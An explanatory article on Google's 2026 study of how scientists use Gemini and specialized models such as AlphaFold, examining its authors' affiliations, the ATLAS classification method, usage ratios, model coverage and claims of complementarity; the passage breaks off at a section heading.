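# "AI in Science: Early Insights": Google's 2026 study of how AI is changing scientific work

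## What the study is and the question it set out to answer

In mid-September 2026 Google published *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study of how scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) and how that use affects their work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined about 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI, with an inventory of 2,690 AI models built for particular scientific tasks and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They present the paper as a first snapshot from a new research programme. It belongs more to economics than to computer science, because its subject is whether AI can speed up discovery enough to matter for economic growth.

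### The authors and their ties

Three people led the work equally and are listed alphabetically: Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google; Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory; and Juan Mateos-Garcia, also of Google DeepMind. Of the 18 authors, 15 give Google or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and four of those also give a university. The other three belong to MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The last author, James Manyika, is senior vice-president at Google-Alphabet and president for Research, Labs, Tech & Society, according to the biographical note to Manyika's *Introductory Notes* (2026).

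Most of the authors work for a company that sells one of the tools they study and built the most famous of the others. Some had also taken a public position beforehand. Mateos-Garcia co-wrote *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), an optimistic Google DeepMind essay. Of the five works that the study cites for optimism about AI and scientific progress, two share authors with it, and a third is by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a rival AI company.

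None of this makes the numbers wrong. It matters most for results that outsiders cannot check, such as those from the Gemini logs, which only Google holds. To their credit, the authors report several findings that a marketing department would have left out, such as the time scientists lose to checking AI output. But even the less flattering results fit what the company was already saying. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) had named the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

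### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists hold that living standards rise in the long run mainly because people find new ideas, such as better seeds, cheaper chips and drugs that work. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, "If AI pushes science, it will also be pushing economic growth."

The reason for wanting a push is a result from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from growth models in which long-run growth is a product of two terms:

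$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}$$

Research productivity is the rate of new ideas or technical progress per unit of research effort. Clancy's review for the OECD, which borrows the title *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, explains that the effective number of researchers is total spending on research and development divided by a scientist's wage, so money for equipment and materials counts too. A budget of $20 million at a salary of $20,000 gives 1,000 effective researchers, as does $80 million at $80,000.

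Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers has been rising substantially while research productivity has been falling sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Maintaining that doubling needed more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of their paper as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate was unchanged, research productivity must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of its old level. They report that research productivity also fell across the industries, products and firms they examined.

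According to Clancy, the disagreement is about how to measure progress. Few people dispute the data. In the case of US corn, yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year from 1980 to 2008, while research effort on American agriculture stayed roughly constant. As a percentage, that gain shrank from 1.5% a year to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues think constant effort should produce constant *percentage* growth, so they conclude that ideas got harder to find. Someone who is satisfied with constant absolute gains would not draw that conclusion.

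Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) question this diagnosis in a more recent reply, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that average patents per unit of research input are rising. The relationship between a firm's patent growth and its labour productivity growth has stayed fairly steady, but the growth that remains after controlling for patents has declined. If they are right, AI that speeds up invention would still help the economy, but it would not fix whatever slowed it down. However, patents are a rough measure of ideas, and a firm can file more of them for smaller inventions.

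Codreanu and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Park and colleagues on the declining "disruptiveness" of papers and patents. A disruptive work is one that later authors cite without also citing what came before it. This evidence is shakier than Bloom's, because a work with no recorded references automatically gets the maximum disruptiveness score. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) traces the decline to such records. In a random sample of them, 98% of the patents and 93% of the papers did contain references in the original documents, but the databases had missed them. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding with a regression that gives works without references a separate term, and the scores of papers still fall through the 1950s and 1960s. The case for falling research productivity does not depend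 on this result, because Bloom and colleagues measured something else.

When Codreanu and colleagues write that scientists report "productivity gains", they mean hours saved. Research productivity in Bloom's sense means ideas or technical progress per unit of effort. A scientist can save a day a week and find nothing new in that time, so hours saved are only indirect evidence of higher research productivity.

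### Two kinds of AI

The study measures two kinds of AI tool. A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose AI, trained mostly on text, that can write, code and analyse. Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A specialized model does one narrow scientific job, such as forecasting the weather or searching for new materials. The standard example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which learns from known protein structures to predict unexplored ones. This saves laboratories much of the money and labour of determining the structures by experiment (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*). Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for creating AlphaFold 2.

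This division is based on breadth of purpose. It does not quite match the more familiar one between predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts from patterns in data, and generative AI, which produces new text or data. A specialized model can be predictive or generative.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that most AI models for science come from universities and government institutions, while industry dominates general-purpose AI. Google's commercial interest is therefore probably strongest in the half of the study about LLMs, although Google also developed AlphaFold, a model for science.

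### Hopes and fears

The largest hope in the paper is that AI could be the "invention of a method of invention". Most inventions raise output once, but a new way of inventing could raise the growth rate itself for a long time, because each later discovery comes faster. Codreanu and colleagues compare this possibility with the US record of roughly 2% annual growth per person over the last 150 years, which ageing populations and government debt now threaten.

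They also list several fears, including a flood of low-quality papers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) uses the term *epistemic pollution* for work that looks like a legitimate contribution but that nobody can rely on, whether it is careless or fraudulent. The same paper cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference, which raises the prospect of AI reviewing AI-generated work. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that some publishers have begun to limit daily submissions. It also describes a deeper risk that scholars will lose the ability to tell good work from the rest.

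In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) raise a subtler fear, that AI could give scientists mistaken beliefs about how well they understand something. A scientist may think an explanation goes deeper than it does. Scientists across a field may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. Messeri and Crockett warn of a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less", and they doubt that better models would fix this, because the problem lies in how people place their trust.

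That second illusion leads to the fear that research will become narrower, and Hao and colleagues found some evidence of this. They used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations, but AI-assisted papers as a group covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. A major reason appeared to be that AI work concentrates in areas with abundant data. Scientists chose whether to use AI, so differences between the scientists themselves may explain some of the gap in papers and citations, although the gap remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers. Most of the period also predates LLMs, and Hao and colleagues call their results for the latest tools preliminary.

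The last fear is that well-funded laboratories will pull further ahead of poor ones if frontier research comes to need large amounts of computing power.

### Why the data were missing

Codreanu and colleagues complain that these debates have relied on little empirical evidence. The older evidence is extensive, but it comes from publications, citations and patents, which appear long after the work and reveal AI use only when it leaves a trace. Hao and colleagues, for example, used a classifier to search the titles and abstracts of 41 million papers and found AI use in 310,957 of them, or 0.75%. A chemist who asks a chatbot to repair a plotting script will not mention it in an abstract, so a search of abstracts will not count her.

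AI companies can see that chemist, because their servers log the request. Until 2026, however, their researchers had mostly used such logs to study the labour market as a whole. Anthropic's data are a good example. The company sorted a week of queries to Claude from August 2025 into 17,659 tasks from O\*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations and what people do in them. Others then put the results to work on questions about jobs: *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) turns them into a measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI. Scientists are in there somewhere, but as a few occupations among hundreds. (The gap has begun to close since September: Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, did for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) for Claude, what no company had done before Google's paper on anything like this scale.)

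### Three sources and four findings

The Gemini data come from ATLAS, Google's Activity, Task, Landscape, and Adoption Study. They cover the Gemini app, the conversational AI Mode in Google Search, and the interface programmers use to call the model from their own software. Google anonymized the interactions, and the authors filtered them to isolate scientific work. For the specialized models, the authors gathered publication and citation records. In the survey, scientists reported the time they saved and the obstacles they met, which the other two sources can't show. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the respondents came from online panels, which may have drawn too many frequent AI users. To make the three sources comparable, the authors map them all to one taxonomy of scientific tasks that MIT FutureTech drew up.

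They report four findings.

1. Scientists use AI widely. Scientific occupations account for more of Gemini's use than their share of employment would predict, and nearly half of the surveyed scientists use some form of AI every day. They use specialized models about as much as coding assistants. Use is geographically concentrated, and it rises with the size of a country's scientific workforce.
2. LLMs and specialized models are complements, meaning that having one makes the other more valuable. Scientists turn to LLMs for general analysis, coding and writing, and to specialized models for predictions, simulations and data in their own field. The two overlap little in the tasks they serve.
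3. Scientists say that AI saves them just under seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of the time back into research. They also report more insights from other fields.
4. The bottleneck, the stage that most limits the whole process, is moving downstream, towards experiments, data collection and validation. About 44% of respondents said that their own main bottleneck had shifted that way over the past two years, and 41% that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Many spend a good part of the saved time checking what the AI produced, and the authors see a tilt towards safer questions.

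## How Gemini conversations were used to measure scientific work

Google built ATLAS to study the whole economy, including how people use AI at home. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues described it in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (2026), two months before the science study came out. For the science study, Codreanu and colleagues had to identify the scientists in ATLAS, which was difficult because Gemini users are not asked what they do for a living.

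### What the sample contains

ATLAS holds 14,653,926 interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026, about five million from each of three products. Google left out very short queries, queries from its staff accounts and queries Gemini did not answer. The definition of an interaction depends on the product.

| Product | One interaction is | Missing from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | a whole conversation | attached files |
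| AI Mode in Google Search | a whole conversation | attached files, ordinary searches |
| Gemini API, the interface for programmers | one request and its response | the content of all paid use, and of all use in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area |

Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that they treat interactions from the three products as equivalent. This matters for science because one interaction can represent very different amounts of work. A chemist who spends an afternoon discussing an analysis in the Gemini app produces one interaction, while a colleague whose script sends 10,000 abstracts to the API, one at a time, produces 10,000. They weight each product by its share of all interactions, which corrects for the equal sampling but not for this difference. The effect could be large. About 13% of the use of the app and AI Mode concerns work, compared with 98.8% of API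 use, so roughly four-fifths of the work interactions in the unweighted sample must come from the API.

The gaps also affect some scientists more than others. Any analysis of tasks excludes laboratories that pay for API access and all British scientists who use the API, although Britain is one of the two countries in the study's survey. ATLAS also omits Google's enterprise cloud, its office software and its coding tool Antigravity, and it has no data from ChatGPT, Claude or any other company's AI. If scientists prefer another product for programming, for example, Gemini's logs will understate how much code they write with AI.

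The two-week study period began on Easter Monday, a public holiday in Britain and much of Europe. Iscenko and colleagues warn that early April is also tax season in the United States, which may have raised the apparent use by accountants and similar occupations. Two weeks is too short to show a trend, or how use changes over the year with grant deadlines and field seasons.

### From a conversation to an occupation

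ATLAS infers a person's occupation from the topic of their conversation. In a hypothetical example, someone asks the Gemini app why a protein test shows two bands instead of the expected one.

1. Software strips out names, contact details and other personal information.
2. A classifier decides whether the conversation concerns work. This one does.
3. Gemini writes a short summary, perhaps "troubleshooting a protein detection experiment", and the system discards the full text.
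4. A Google DeepMind tool called OCTO groups the summary with similar ones into a cluster, and Gemini summarizes the cluster.
5. OCTO matches the cluster to an occupation and a task in the official US classifications. Here the match might be biochemists, and a task about running laboratory tests.

The system drops any cluster with fewer than ten different users.

These steps protect privacy well, but they remove detail. Each cluster is given one occupation, which applies to everyone in it. If a biologist, a marketing analyst and a student all ask for help with the same kind of chart, they may all be classified as data scientists. The ten-user rule probably removes more detail from science than from most other work, because specialists ask about things that few others ask about. Some of those questions will be included in broader clusters, but their specifics will be lost. Iscenko and colleagues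 say that their minimum cluster sizes make them underestimate the diversity of languages in the data, and the same problem applies to rare research topics.

Google checked the results in three ways. It generated artificial conversations for known occupations and tasks and measured how often the system identified the right category. It also compared human ratings with each other and with the AI's, and asked people whether they approved of the AI's labels. Iscenko and colleagues report that their classifiers did at least as well as human experts in these tests. They are less confident in their findings about narrow occupations than in those about broad groups.

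The artificial conversations are the weakest of the three checks. Gemini wrote them from the official categories, so the correct answer for each was known in advance, and the text probably contained clues to it that real people leave out. Agreement between raters doesn't help much when those clues are missing, because two experts may agree that a request to shorten a paragraph came from an editor when a physicist sent it.

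### Three filters for science

To isolate scientific work, Codreanu and colleagues applied three filters. A classifier first removed educational interactions and those unrelated to work. A student stuck on a thermodynamics problem can sound very much like a physicist, so keeping educational interactions would have added a lot of homework to the sample. The researchers then kept only interactions from the detailed occupations in which research is concentrated. Those occupations also include many people who are not doing science, so another classifier searched the remaining interactions for research as the OECD defines it.

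The OECD's definition comes from the *Frascati Manual*, the international standard for measuring research and development, named after the Italian town where experts discussed its first version in 1963. Research and development, in the manual's sense, is creative and systematic work that aims to add to the stock of knowledge or to find new applications for it. An activity has to meet five criteria:

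- **Novel.** It aims at findings that are new to the field, and not just to the person doing the work.
- **Creative.** It rests on original ideas or hypotheses. A routine change to an existing product does not qualify.
- **Uncertain.** Nobody can be sure beforehand what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take.
- **Systematic.** Someone plans it, pays for it and keeps records.
- **Transferable or reproducible.** Others could use the results or repeat the work.

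An activity must meet all five criteria, at least in principle, to count as research. Measuring a patient's blood sugar is part of research when it is done in a trial of a new drug, because the trial meets the criteria, but not when a hospital laboratory does it for a diagnosis.

This is a sensible definition to borrow. Governments already use it to count researchers and research spending, so numbers built on it can be compared with official statistics. But it is awkward to apply to chat logs, because the criteria describe projects and the logs contain only fragments of them. The hospital technician and the trial scientist might ask Gemini the same question about a faulty blood-sugar reading, and nothing in the question would show whether anyone was uncertain about the outcome of a larger study, or whether the results would be published. A classifier strict enough to exclude routine testing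 would also exclude much of the daily work of science. ATLAS makes classification harder still, because its final dataset keeps neither the original conversations nor their individual summaries. If the science classifier worked from that dataset, it classified descriptions of whole clusters.

About 360,000 interactions that may relate directly to real research remained, according to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study. That is some 2.5% of the ATLAS sample. The number is larger than the 207,000 research sessions that Anthropic analysed, although a session and an interaction are different units.

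The figure of 15 million that appears in the study's abstract therefore describes the haystack. The findings about scientific tasks rest on the 360,000.

### A shared list of scientific tasks

The official US classifications can identify scientists but are too coarse to describe their work. They were designed for the labour market and cover all of science with a few dozen occupations. The MIT FutureTech taxonomy, developed by Joseph Emmens and colleagues, is finer. A task is a piece of work done to reach a particular result, such as cleaning a dataset, reviewing the literature on a question or planning an experiment. It is smaller than a job and larger than a single action like typing a command.

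The taxonomy attaches its tasks to the subfields of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research that connects publications with their authors, institutions, topics and citations. OpenAlex divides research into 26 broad fields and about 250 subfields. The subfield matters because the same general activity differs from one to another. "Collecting data" means pointing a telescope in astronomy and interviewing people in sociology, and an AI that helps with one may be useless for the other. OpenAlex has also linked its subfields to the OECD's classification of research fields, so one could in principle compare AI use in a field with what governments report about that field.

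OpenAlex assigns topics automatically, and these topics are still evolving, according to *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), which draws on 48,000 OpenAlex records. Some errors in the catalogue will carry over into any work that uses its subfields.

Such a list of tasks is needed to compare the conversations in the logs with the specialized models in the inventory and with the survey answers about people's working week. Once each has been matched to a task, researchers can ask whether scientists use Gemini for the same work that a specialized model does, or whether the tasks that take up most of a scientist's week are the ones they use AI for.

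A list of the kinds of work scientists do also shows which kinds are missing from the data. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has made a similar list for AI research, with six categories of work. It argues that without one, people risk extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. Google can easily measure Gemini's logs, but they contain almost no trace of hours spent at a laboratory bench, and a list that includes bench work makes that gap visible.

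The results depend on how finely the list divides the work. Two tools that both "analyse data" seem to serve the same purpose on a short list, but may fall under unrelated tasks on a longer one.

### How much scientists use Gemini

The headline measure is the usage ratio:

$$\text{usage ratio} = \frac{\text{occupation's share of Gemini work use}}{\text{occupation's share of employment}}$$

A ratio of 1 means an occupation uses Gemini as much as expected for its size. Sina reports that the study found a ratio of about 1.8 for six research-intensive groups of occupations and about 2.7 for core scientists in the life, physical and social sciences.

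An example with invented numbers illustrates a ratio of 2.7. An economy has 100,000 workers, of whom 1,000 are scientists. The workers have 50,000 work conversations with Gemini, including 1,350 by scientists. Scientists make up 1% of employment and 2.7% of conversations, so their ratio is 2.7.

Now suppose that half of the 100,000 workers have jobs in kitchens, shops and warehouses and never use Gemini at work. The other 50,000 work at desks and have all 50,000 conversations, an average of one each. The scientists average 1.35 each, which is 2.7 times the average for all workers but only 1.35 times the average for desk workers. An occupation with a ratio of 1.8 would average 0.9 conversations per worker, slightly fewer than the average desk worker has.

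The real economy is not divided this neatly, but comparing any office occupation with all workers does make it look more over-represented. In ATLAS, home health aides, fast-food workers and cashiers are among the most under-represented groups. Comparing scientists with engineers, lawyers or analysts would better show whether they are unusual.

The original ATLAS paper suggests that scientists are not at the very top. Among broad groups, Iscenko and colleagues found the most over-representation in computing and mathematics, in business and finance, and in arts, design and media. Among detailed occupations, the highest-ranked included financial analysts, market research analysts, software developers and network administrators. This second ranking calls for some caution because it uses the *difference* between share of use and share of employment, which favours large occupations. An occupation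 with 5% of employment and 10% of use has a difference of 5 points and a ratio of 2. The invented scientists have a higher ratio but a difference of only 1.7 points. Even so, the science study's abstract, which says that scientists use AI more than most other occupations, is safer than its introduction, which says that they lead other occupations.

The two parts of the ratio may also cover different people. Employment figures come from official statistics, which classify people by their jobs. In the US system, a biology professor who both teaches and does research counts as a postsecondary teacher, and many doctoral students do not count as scientists either. Usage figures come from the content of conversations, so when the professor asks Gemini about gene expression data, the system may well label the conversation as a biologist's. The professor then adds to the scientists' share of use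 but not to their share of employment, which makes the ratio too high. In the invented economy, if 350 of the 1,350 conversations came from such people, the true ratio for the 1,000 scientists would be 2.0 instead of 2.7.

The ratio could just as easily be too low. Iscenko and colleagues list software development related to scientific analysis among the common tasks of their most over-represented occupations, which include software developers but no scientists. Some of the people doing that task may have been scientists. The published checks don't show whether the ratio is too high or too low. It seems safe to conclude that scientists use Gemini more than the average worker, since it would take a large error to bring 2.7 down to 1 and the scientists' own survey answers also suggest higher use, but the exact figure is much less reliable.

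### What they use it for

Sina reports that quantitative data analysis and modelling make up about 42% of the scientific interactions, followed by communicating results and writing. Scientists also ask for help with research code, statistics, literature reviews, experimental protocols and project management.

This fits what ATLAS found in the economy as a whole. Iscenko and colleagues sorted tasks by whether they follow fixed rules and whether they are mental, manual or interpersonal. Mental tasks that call for judgement and problem-solving, such as testing hypotheses and much other scientific analysis, make up 35% of the tasks in the official US list but 65% of work interactions with Gemini.

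The 42% might still partly reflect how ATLAS counts usage. Analysis is the sort of work that people automate through the API, where every request counts separately, so a few scripts that send many requests could count as much as many scientists. Liao and colleagues averaged over individual scientists instead of pooling their messages, and found that reading and writing were the most common uses of ChatGPT.

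The percentages measure how often people ask for help, which is a poor guide to how much they gain. A conversation that reveals a flaw that would have ruined a year's work counts the same as one that reformats references. Iscenko and colleagues state that a completed conversation does not show that the user achieved anything, saved time or produced economic value. The logs also don't show what happened afterwards, so a scientist who throws away Gemini's analysis and starts again looks the same as one who publishes it.

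### When a conversation could be anyone's

The most direct criticism of this method comes from economists who used a survey instead. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of workers how they use generative AI and linked the answers to detailed occupations and tasks. They argue that measures based on chat logs are conceptually different from theirs and tend to assign too many chats to generic activities that span many occupations.

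A request to make a paragraph clearer contains little information about who sent it. A survey respondent can explain that they are an oceanographer writing up results, but a classifier has only the paragraph or, in ATLAS, a summary of a cluster of similar requests. It will tend to assign a label that fits all of them, such as "editing text".

This could distort the science study in two ways. Scientists' generic requests may never reach the science sample, because the system has already classified them as the work of editors or programmers. The requests that do reach it may look more generic than they were. For example, a climate scientist's correction for sensor drift might be recorded only as quantitative analysis. The two largest categories in the Gemini results, analysis and communication, are broad enough to include many such specialized tasks.

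One result in ATLAS is compatible with the criticism. Iscenko and colleagues scored the expertise each task requires by how rare and specialized the words in its official description are. Among mental tasks, Gemini use was most over-represented where expertise was lowest. People may really use AI most for simple tasks, but a system that favors generic labels would produce the same pattern, since generic descriptions use common words.

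ATLAS has several safeguards against misclassification. Its summaries keep details that help with classification, including any specialized tools or professional knowledge mentioned in a conversation. Before matching begins, Gemini adds detail to the official descriptions of occupations and tasks. The system then searches occupations and tasks together, from broad groups to narrow ones, and shuffles the options because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list. Codreanu and colleagues add their own classifier for science and a more detailed set of tasks.

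These measures should reduce errors when a conversation contains some clue about its author, but they can't do much otherwise. Google could test the system on real conversations, including vague ones, by asking a sample of Gemini users, with their consent, for their occupation and what they were working on, then comparing the answers with the labels.

The survey by Bick and colleagues also has weaknesses, since people forget what they used AI for and may describe it inaccurately. Reassuringly, both methods give a similar broad picture, with AI use spread across many occupations but shallow within them, although "shallow" means something different in each study. Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. Iscenko and colleagues found that in the median occupation with some use, only 21% of the official tasks had at least 25 Gemini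 users. This ATLAS figure is a share of tasks, not people, so it does not mean that the average worker uses AI for a fifth of the job.

### Where they use it

Scientific use of Gemini rises with the size of a country's scientific workforce. This is expected, since a country with more scientists should have more scientific conversations even if its scientists are no keener on AI than others. Use per scientist would be more informative, because it would show whether researchers in poorer countries are falling behind or catching up.

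ATLAS does give figures per person for AI use in general, and they closely follow income. A country with 1% higher income per person has about 0.9% higher use per person. The fifth of countries with the lowest use has 17% of the population and produces 2% of the conversations, while the fifth with the highest use has 11% of the population and produces 30%. Some middle-income countries in Latin America and the Middle East use AI about as much as Western Europe does. If scientific use follows the same pattern, its concentration in a few countries reflects both where scientists work and how much each of them uses AI.

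Iscenko and colleagues adjust their country comparisons for how widely people use Google's apps in each place. This adjustment is of limited help with China, which has one of the world's largest scientific workforces and blocks most Google services. In Europe, the content of API requests is unavailable, so nobody can tell which requests are scientific. An analysis of scientific use by country will therefore tend to undercount European scientists who use Gemini through the API.

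## Specialized scientific models and how they divide the work with LLMs

Gemini's logs don't include most of the AI that scientists use outside a chatbot. A biologist who looks up a predicted protein structure, or a meteorologist who runs a neural weather model, may never type a question into Gemini. Codreanu and colleagues used their inventory of 2,690 specialized models to cover these tools.

### What counts as a model

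The length of such a list depends on the criteria for inclusion. Two of the study's co-authors, Ana Trišović and Neil Thompson of MIT FutureTech, had helped compile a similar list the year before for *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The team built on a collection by Epoch AI, checked 2,100 candidate systems by hand and kept 1,629. To qualify, a model had to be pretrained, to have required substantial data, computing power and expertise, and to be easy to reuse for many later tasks. These criteria exclude, for example, a small neural network that a laboratory trains on its own microscope images for a single paper.

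Google's inventory lists 2,690 models, all of them specialized, while about half of the 1,629 on the other list are language models. The inventory must therefore include many newer or smaller models that the other list leaves out. Its length also depends on the rules for counting versions and offshoots. AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold, a related tool, could count as one model or three, so the figure of 2,690 is best read as "a few thousand".

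### Why coverage falls from 100% to 24%

According to Sina, the models cover all 26 of OpenAlex's broad fields and 83% of its subfields. But they cover only about 24.3% of core research tasks, even with teaching and administration excluded.

Most of the difference comes from the size of the unit, because a single model is enough for a field of any size to count as covered. The inventory has on average more than 100 models per field, so it would be surprising if any field had none. It has only about 11 for each of the 252 subfields that *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) counts in OpenAlex. If a hypothetical subfield had 20 research tasks and only five of them had a model, the subfield would count as covered even though three-quarters of its tasks would not.

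Models that predict or classify are also little help with some parts of research, such as choosing a question, recruiting patients, repairing an instrument and writing the paper. Even a perfect collection of specialized models would therefore be useful for well under 100% of research tasks.

The 24.3% is not a share of scientists' time, since one task may take an hour and another a year. A task counts as covered once a model for it exists, even if the model is poor or nobody uses it.

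### What citations can show

Codreanu and colleagues call the models "highly cited" and treat this as a sign of adoption. For AlphaFold 2, the obvious example, *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) reports over 10,000 citations of the paper that introduced it. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports more than 47,000 on Google Scholar, which counts citations more broadly. Many of those came from computer scientists and computational biologists working on similar algorithms, who are closer to competitors than users.

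Trišović and colleagues measured how much citation counts overestimate the use of foundation models. They collected 1.4 million passages in which papers cite a foundation model and sorted them into background mentions, use of the model as it is, and use after further training. Over five years, citation counts overestimated adoption by 160%, or 26 papers counted for every 10 that used a model. They estimate that in 2024, 1.1% of all publications used a foundation model unchanged and 0.3% customized one.

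Citations can also miss real use. The hosts of the AlphaFold database ask its users to cite any of three papers, yet Hill and Stein found that only about 2% of protein papers did so in 2024. They suspect that many users ignore the request. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report 1.34 million visitors to the database from more than 190 countries, which also suggests a lot of use that never reaches a reference list. (One of those three authors, Juan Mateos-Garcia, co-led the Google study.)

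Citations also lag behind a model's release. Trišović and colleagues found that the models scientists use are typically at least three years old when the paper comes out, and about six years old in physics. A few famous models may also account for most of the high citation total for the 2,690 models. High citation counts are good evidence that scientists know about specialized models, but weak evidence of how many use them. The survey is a better source for that, despite its own problems.

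### One project, several tools

Codreanu and colleagues describe a division of labour between general-purpose LLMs and models that predict, simulate, classify or generate data within one field. This division is easiest to see in a single project.

Hill and Stein describe how a specialized model, AlphaFold, helped the biochemist Andrea Pauli study how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Pauli's laboratory had found a protein on the egg's surface, Bouncer, that is essential for fertilization, but did not know how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold then provided the structure of another protein, Tmem81, whose role in reproduction was unknown. This led the team to hypothesize that three sperm proteins, including Tmem81, form a complex that recognizes Bouncer. They confirmed the hypothesis with further experiments and published the result in *Cell* in 2024.

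Sina sketches how a life scientist might now combine such a model with an LLM. Applied to a project like Pauli's, the work could go like this:

1. An LLM searches and summarizes the literature on sperm proteins.
2. AlphaFold supplies predicted structures for the candidates, with a score for how confident it is about the position of each amino acid, the units that make up a protein.
3. The LLM writes a script that discards the low-confidence predictions.
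4. Another specialized model simulates how the atoms of the proteins move, to see whether the suspected complex holds together.
5. The team disables the genes in living fish and checks whether the eggs are still fertile.
6. The LLM helps with the statistical tests and the first draft.

The LLM and the specialized models would seem to do the same job if a short list of tasks put steps 2, 3 and 4 and half of step 6 under "data analysis". The overlap would disappear on a longer list that separated predicting a structure, filtering a dataset, simulating a molecule and testing for significance. Sina reports that the study found this pattern.

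The more detailed list is the better guide because scientists choose tools for particular jobs. They wouldn't use AlphaFold to run a significance test, for example. But a list that is detailed enough can make almost any two tools appear not to overlap, including some that compete. The study also compares what people ask Gemini to do with what specialized models are designed to do. If an LLM can do a task that few scientists have tried giving it, the logs may show less overlap than is possible.

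Trišović and colleagues found that vision models, which analyse images, made up 62% of foundation model use in published scientific papers, and language models 25%. In biology and chemistry, models built for biology were the most used. Papers leave out most everyday chatbot use, and the logs leave out most use of specialized models, so some of the apparent separation may come from how each kind of use is recorded.

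### Are they complements?

Doing different things is not enough to make two tools complements. A dishwasher and a lawnmower have no tasks in common, and owning one does nothing for the value of the other. Complementarity in the economist's sense requires that the LLM add more when the scientist also has the specialized model. If $V(L,S)$ is a laboratory's output, with $L$ and $S$ equal to 1 when it has an LLM and a specialized model and 0 when it does not, the condition is

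$$V(1,1) - V(0,1) > V(1,0) - V(0,0)$$

There is a good argument that LLMs and specialized models are often complements, even when they never interact, because each shortens a different part of the same project. Suppose a laboratory spends four months of a project on coding and writing, four on working out a structure, and four on everything else, so it finishes one project a year. An LLM that halves the coding and writing time cuts the project to 10 months, or 1.2 projects a year. A specialized model that halves the structural work does the same. With both, a project takes eight months and the laboratory finishes 1.5 a year. The LLM therefore adds 0.2 projects a year by itself, but 0.3 if the laboratory already uses the specialized model.

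The argument depends on scientists using both tools in the same project. If one group uses LLMs to write and another uses specialized models to predict, the gains just add together. Task overlap can't distinguish these cases, because it shows what each tool does, not whether scientists use them together. In its introduction, "AI in Science: Early Insights" calls the two "economic complements", a stronger claim than limited task overlap can support.

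Better evidence would come from testing whether a change in one tool affects the use or value of the other. A university could give a randomly chosen half of its laboratories access to an LLM, then compare how often the two halves run specialized models. Researchers could also check whether use of a specialized model changed when a much better LLM came out. A survey could ask who uses both and how much time they save, but people who are enthusiastic about one kind of AI are probably enthusiastic about both, so a correlation alone would not show that using one affects the use or value of the other.

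One existing result suggests how LLMs might increase the use of specialized models. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) finds that AlphaFold's effect on structural biologists' collaboration with computer scientists weakened from 2022 to 2024. Its explanation is that simpler tools, better tutorials and a web version made technical help less necessary. If a lack of technical skill kept some biologists from using AlphaFold, an LLM that writes the code should allow more of them to use it. This mechanism is plausible, but this work did not measure LLM use.

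AI agents provide more direct evidence. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, distinguishes assistants, which respond to requests, from agents, which break a large goal into smaller ones and coordinate the steps. Hall reports that James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, has built methods for handing research to both LLMs and specialized tools such as AlphaFold. In such systems, the LLM can use predictions it could not reliably make itself, and a person no longer has to operate the specialized model. This shows that the tools can make each other more useful. Measuring how much would require running the same research problems with both tools, with each alone and with neither, the four terms in the inequality above.

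Google has a commercial interest in how specialized models and LLMs divide scientific work. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Cloud to Offer Specialist AI Models for Science Research* (2026) reports that the company is adding models from the firm SandboxAQ to its cloud marketplace so that researchers can combine them with Gemini.

*Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) argues for a single scientific model that would combine data and knowledge from across the natural sciences. If such a model could match specialized models in their own fields, it would replace them rather than complement them as LLMs did in 2026.

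### What AlphaFold did to later research

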